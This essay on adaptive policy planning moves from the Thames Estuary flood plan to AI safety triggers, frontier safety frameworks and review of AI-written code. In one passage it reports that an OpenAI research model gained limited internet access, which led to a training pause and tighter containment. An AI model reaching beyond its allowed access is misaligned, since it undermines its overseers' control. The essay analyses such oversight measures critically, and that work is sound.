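Assumption-based planning shows when a plan is in trouble, but it gives less guidance on the order of later actions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) offers a method for ordering them. Planners find the tipping point of each possible action, meaning the conditions under which the action stops meeting its objective. A flood wall's tipping point is a particular sea level, and when that level is reached depends on how fast the sea rises.

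Planners then draw a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each line is an action, which ends at its tipping point, and the stations are places where planners can change to another line. The map also shows which early choices would close off later ones. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) say in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* that this helps overcome the paralysis that deep uncertainty can cause. People who disagree about the sea level in 2100 may still agree on what to build next.

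The trigger has to come before the tipping point, early enough for the next action to be ready:

trigger value = value at which the current action fails − expected change during preparation

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind protects 1.42 million people in and around London from tidal floods. Walls along the river hold back ordinary high tides, and the Thames Barrier closes against storm tides. As the sea rises, the barrier must close more often, which leaves less time to maintain it. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Raising the walls upstream lets the agency leave the barrier open during higher tides.

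The agency published the plan in 2012 and updated it in 2023:

| Action | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise downstream defences again | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier, from improving it to building a new one further downstream. The agency must choose by 2040 because design and construction could take most of the 30 years to 2070.

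Measuring sea level alone would not show when to choose. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year review, uses a projected rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 to 2018, so the projection implies an average of about 13 millimetres a year after that. During 30 years of preparation, the sea would rise by 11 centimetres at the earlier rate and 38 centimetres at the projected average. A trigger that allowed for only 11 centimetres would come far too late if the rise accelerated as projected.

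The biggest change to a deadline so far also came from projections. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a simulation of future closures that led the agency to bring forward the first upstream deadline by 15 years. Yet the 2021 review had found no statistically significant increase in closures. The barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14 but more than ten times in only two other years. A trigger set at 50 closures in a single year would have been met in 2014, probably too early, while one that required a statistically significant upward trend would still not have been met in 2021.

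When the projections change, the agency moves the deadlines but keeps the required wall heights, so landowners know how high to build. As shaping and hedging actions, it plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods by 2035, which will reduce closures, and to secure land for every barrier option until it chooses one. The plan also has an explicit signpost for one of its assumptions, that every high tide will be forecast to within 20 centimetres by 2040. The plan depends on this because less accurate forecasts mean more precautionary closures. If forecasters miss that target, the upstream walls may have to go up sooner.

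The agency reviews ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. This schedule is reasonable for sea level but much too slow for AI. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double almost 17 times between reviews. The hardest test of the Thames plan will be whether a government pays for a new barrier decades before the old one fails.

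### An AI example: who reads the code?

Suppose an AI company lets AI agents write its research code only if a person reads every change before anyone uses it to train or test a model. This policy assumes that reviewers have time to read carefully. The company can test that assumption by tracking the review load, which is the hours that careful reading would take divided by the hours reviewers have. If the load rises above 100%, reviewers no longer have enough time to read every change carefully.

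Suppose also that the load doubles every six months. The company needs a month to collect the figures, a month to decide and four months to build and test another system of review, or six months in all. Because the load grows by multiplication, the trigger is:

trigger = 100% ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time) = 100% ÷ 2^(6/6) = 50%

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Reviewers have time to read every change carefully |
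| Signpost | Review load, measured monthly |
| Trigger | 50% |
| Preparation time | Six months |
| Shaping action, now | Train more reviewers |
| Hedging action, now | Test AI reviewers alongside people |
| Response at 50% | Build a system in which people read all changes to critical code, and AI reviewers read the rest with human spot checks |
| Response at 100%, if the new system is not ready | Unread changes wait |

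If the load starts doubling every three months, the trigger should fall to 25%. If the company in the example left it at 50%, it would have three months to do six months' work. Such a change is plausible, given how fast Anthropic's reported code output per engineer rose in 2026. The company should therefore recalculate the trigger whenever it measures the load.

Reviewers can keep the load down by skimming, so the company also needs a measure of quality. It could secretly plant 50 known defects a month and count how many the reviewers miss. If they normally catch 90%, an alarm set at ten or more misses would go off by chance about once in 40 months. If the catch rate fell to 70%, the alarm would have a 96% chance of going off in the first month. But planted defects may be easier to spot than the mistakes AI agents make, so a high catch rate would be only weak evidence that reviewers are catching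 those mistakes.

### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described commitments that require a developer to have specified protections in place if its model gains a specified dangerous ability. If the protections are not in place, the developer must delay release or further development. Companies can agree on this response without agreeing on when, or whether, the ability will appear.

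Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, builds in some lead time. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company's early-warning evaluations have a lower alert threshold, which a model should cross before a later model reaches the critical level. At first the company aimed to repeat the tests whenever effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training on an existing model. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be larger than the total improvement possible between tests and while staff prepare the protections.

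*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

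Many of the commitments would not work as triggers. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and typically used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" instead. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development if protections proved inadequate. xAI, for instance, said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

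OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is more exact. It requires a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But waiting to confirm that the pace has lasted uses up lead time. At that pace, three months would bring as much progress as 15 months did in 2024.

The scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than behaviour, and used a standard that their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to develop. They also note that companies with less capable models may find it easy to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

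### When models reached the thresholds

In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its alert threshold for hacking. The company judged that the model was still below the critical level but that a successor might reach it within months, and said it had sped up its work on protections. Alert thresholds should work this way, although outsiders had little means of checking what Google had sped up.

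That May, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help people trying to make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections without waiting for proof. Its threshold for AI research was harder to apply. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says that the model had saturated most of the automated tests. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. If a test stops working just as models approach a threshold, deciding whether they have crossed it becomes a matter of opinion again.

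Unclear wording can have the same effect. Also in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear, and a company that makes vague promises faces less legal risk.

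Companies can also change a threshold before a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. The next version mentions only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An estimate for Google like METR's for Anthropic, of about twice the previous pace, would have raised the question of whether Google had reached the old threshold. The new wording makes it easier for the company to say that it hasn't.

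xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes by Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it removed its promise to pause unilaterally from the third version of its policy, in early 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Readers can dispute that argument, which is better than having to guess at it, but the promise is still gone.

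Yet OpenAI, a leading company, did pause some training later that year. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed without live internet access, and OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

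The September pause followed an incident, which was easier to recognise than an ability such as "meaningful uplift". It also had a clear endpoint, because the company could restart once it had improved containment. A pause prompted by a model becoming too good at AI research might have no clear endpoint. The eleven-day delay therefore shows that a developer can stop in the middle of a race, but it is weak evidence of whether one would stop for a year.

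### Should a trigger act automatically?

Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They add that AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy.

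The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 support the first two points. The argument from past milestones is much weaker, because governments had not promised to act when a model passed a bar exam. Their inaction shows only what happens without a commitment.

Supporters of fixed responses draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Without a prior commitment, people can explain away each new sign, and those deciding how to respond may by then have a product to launch. A written threshold also lets outsiders see when a developer backs away from it, as critics did when Google DeepMind removed a number it had published.

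Sarma and colleagues want triggers that oblige planners to reconsider their assumptions without fixing in advance what they do next. The main advantage is that these triggers can be sensitive, because a false alarm leads to a two-week review instead of a halted training run. Planners can also fit their response to what they find.

A trigger that only starts a reassessment delays action. In the code-review example, a two-month reassessment would leave four months to do six months of work unless the company lowered its trigger to about 40%. Reviewers can also decide every time that nothing needs to change. Rivals learn nothing about what the company or country will do, so this kind of trigger is a poor basis for an agreement in which each side will slow down only if the others do.

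A default would recover some of what is lost. A company could commit to pausing 30 days after a model reaches a threshold unless its board votes to continue and publishes its reasons. The board could still respond to unforeseen circumstances, but if it delayed or couldn't agree, the company would pause instead of continuing as usual.

Much would still depend on who reassesses the plan. The Environment Agency's review made its plan stricter, bringing a deadline forward by 15 years, while the revisions by Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic loosened commitments. Unlike the agency, an AI company has competitors that gain when it takes precautions early, so it would help if outside evaluators, such as the METR staff now working inside Anthropic, decided whether a model had reached the threshold. Fully automatic responses make most sense where they cause little disruption and are easy to reverse,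 such as holding unread code in a queue or cutting a model's internet access for a few days.
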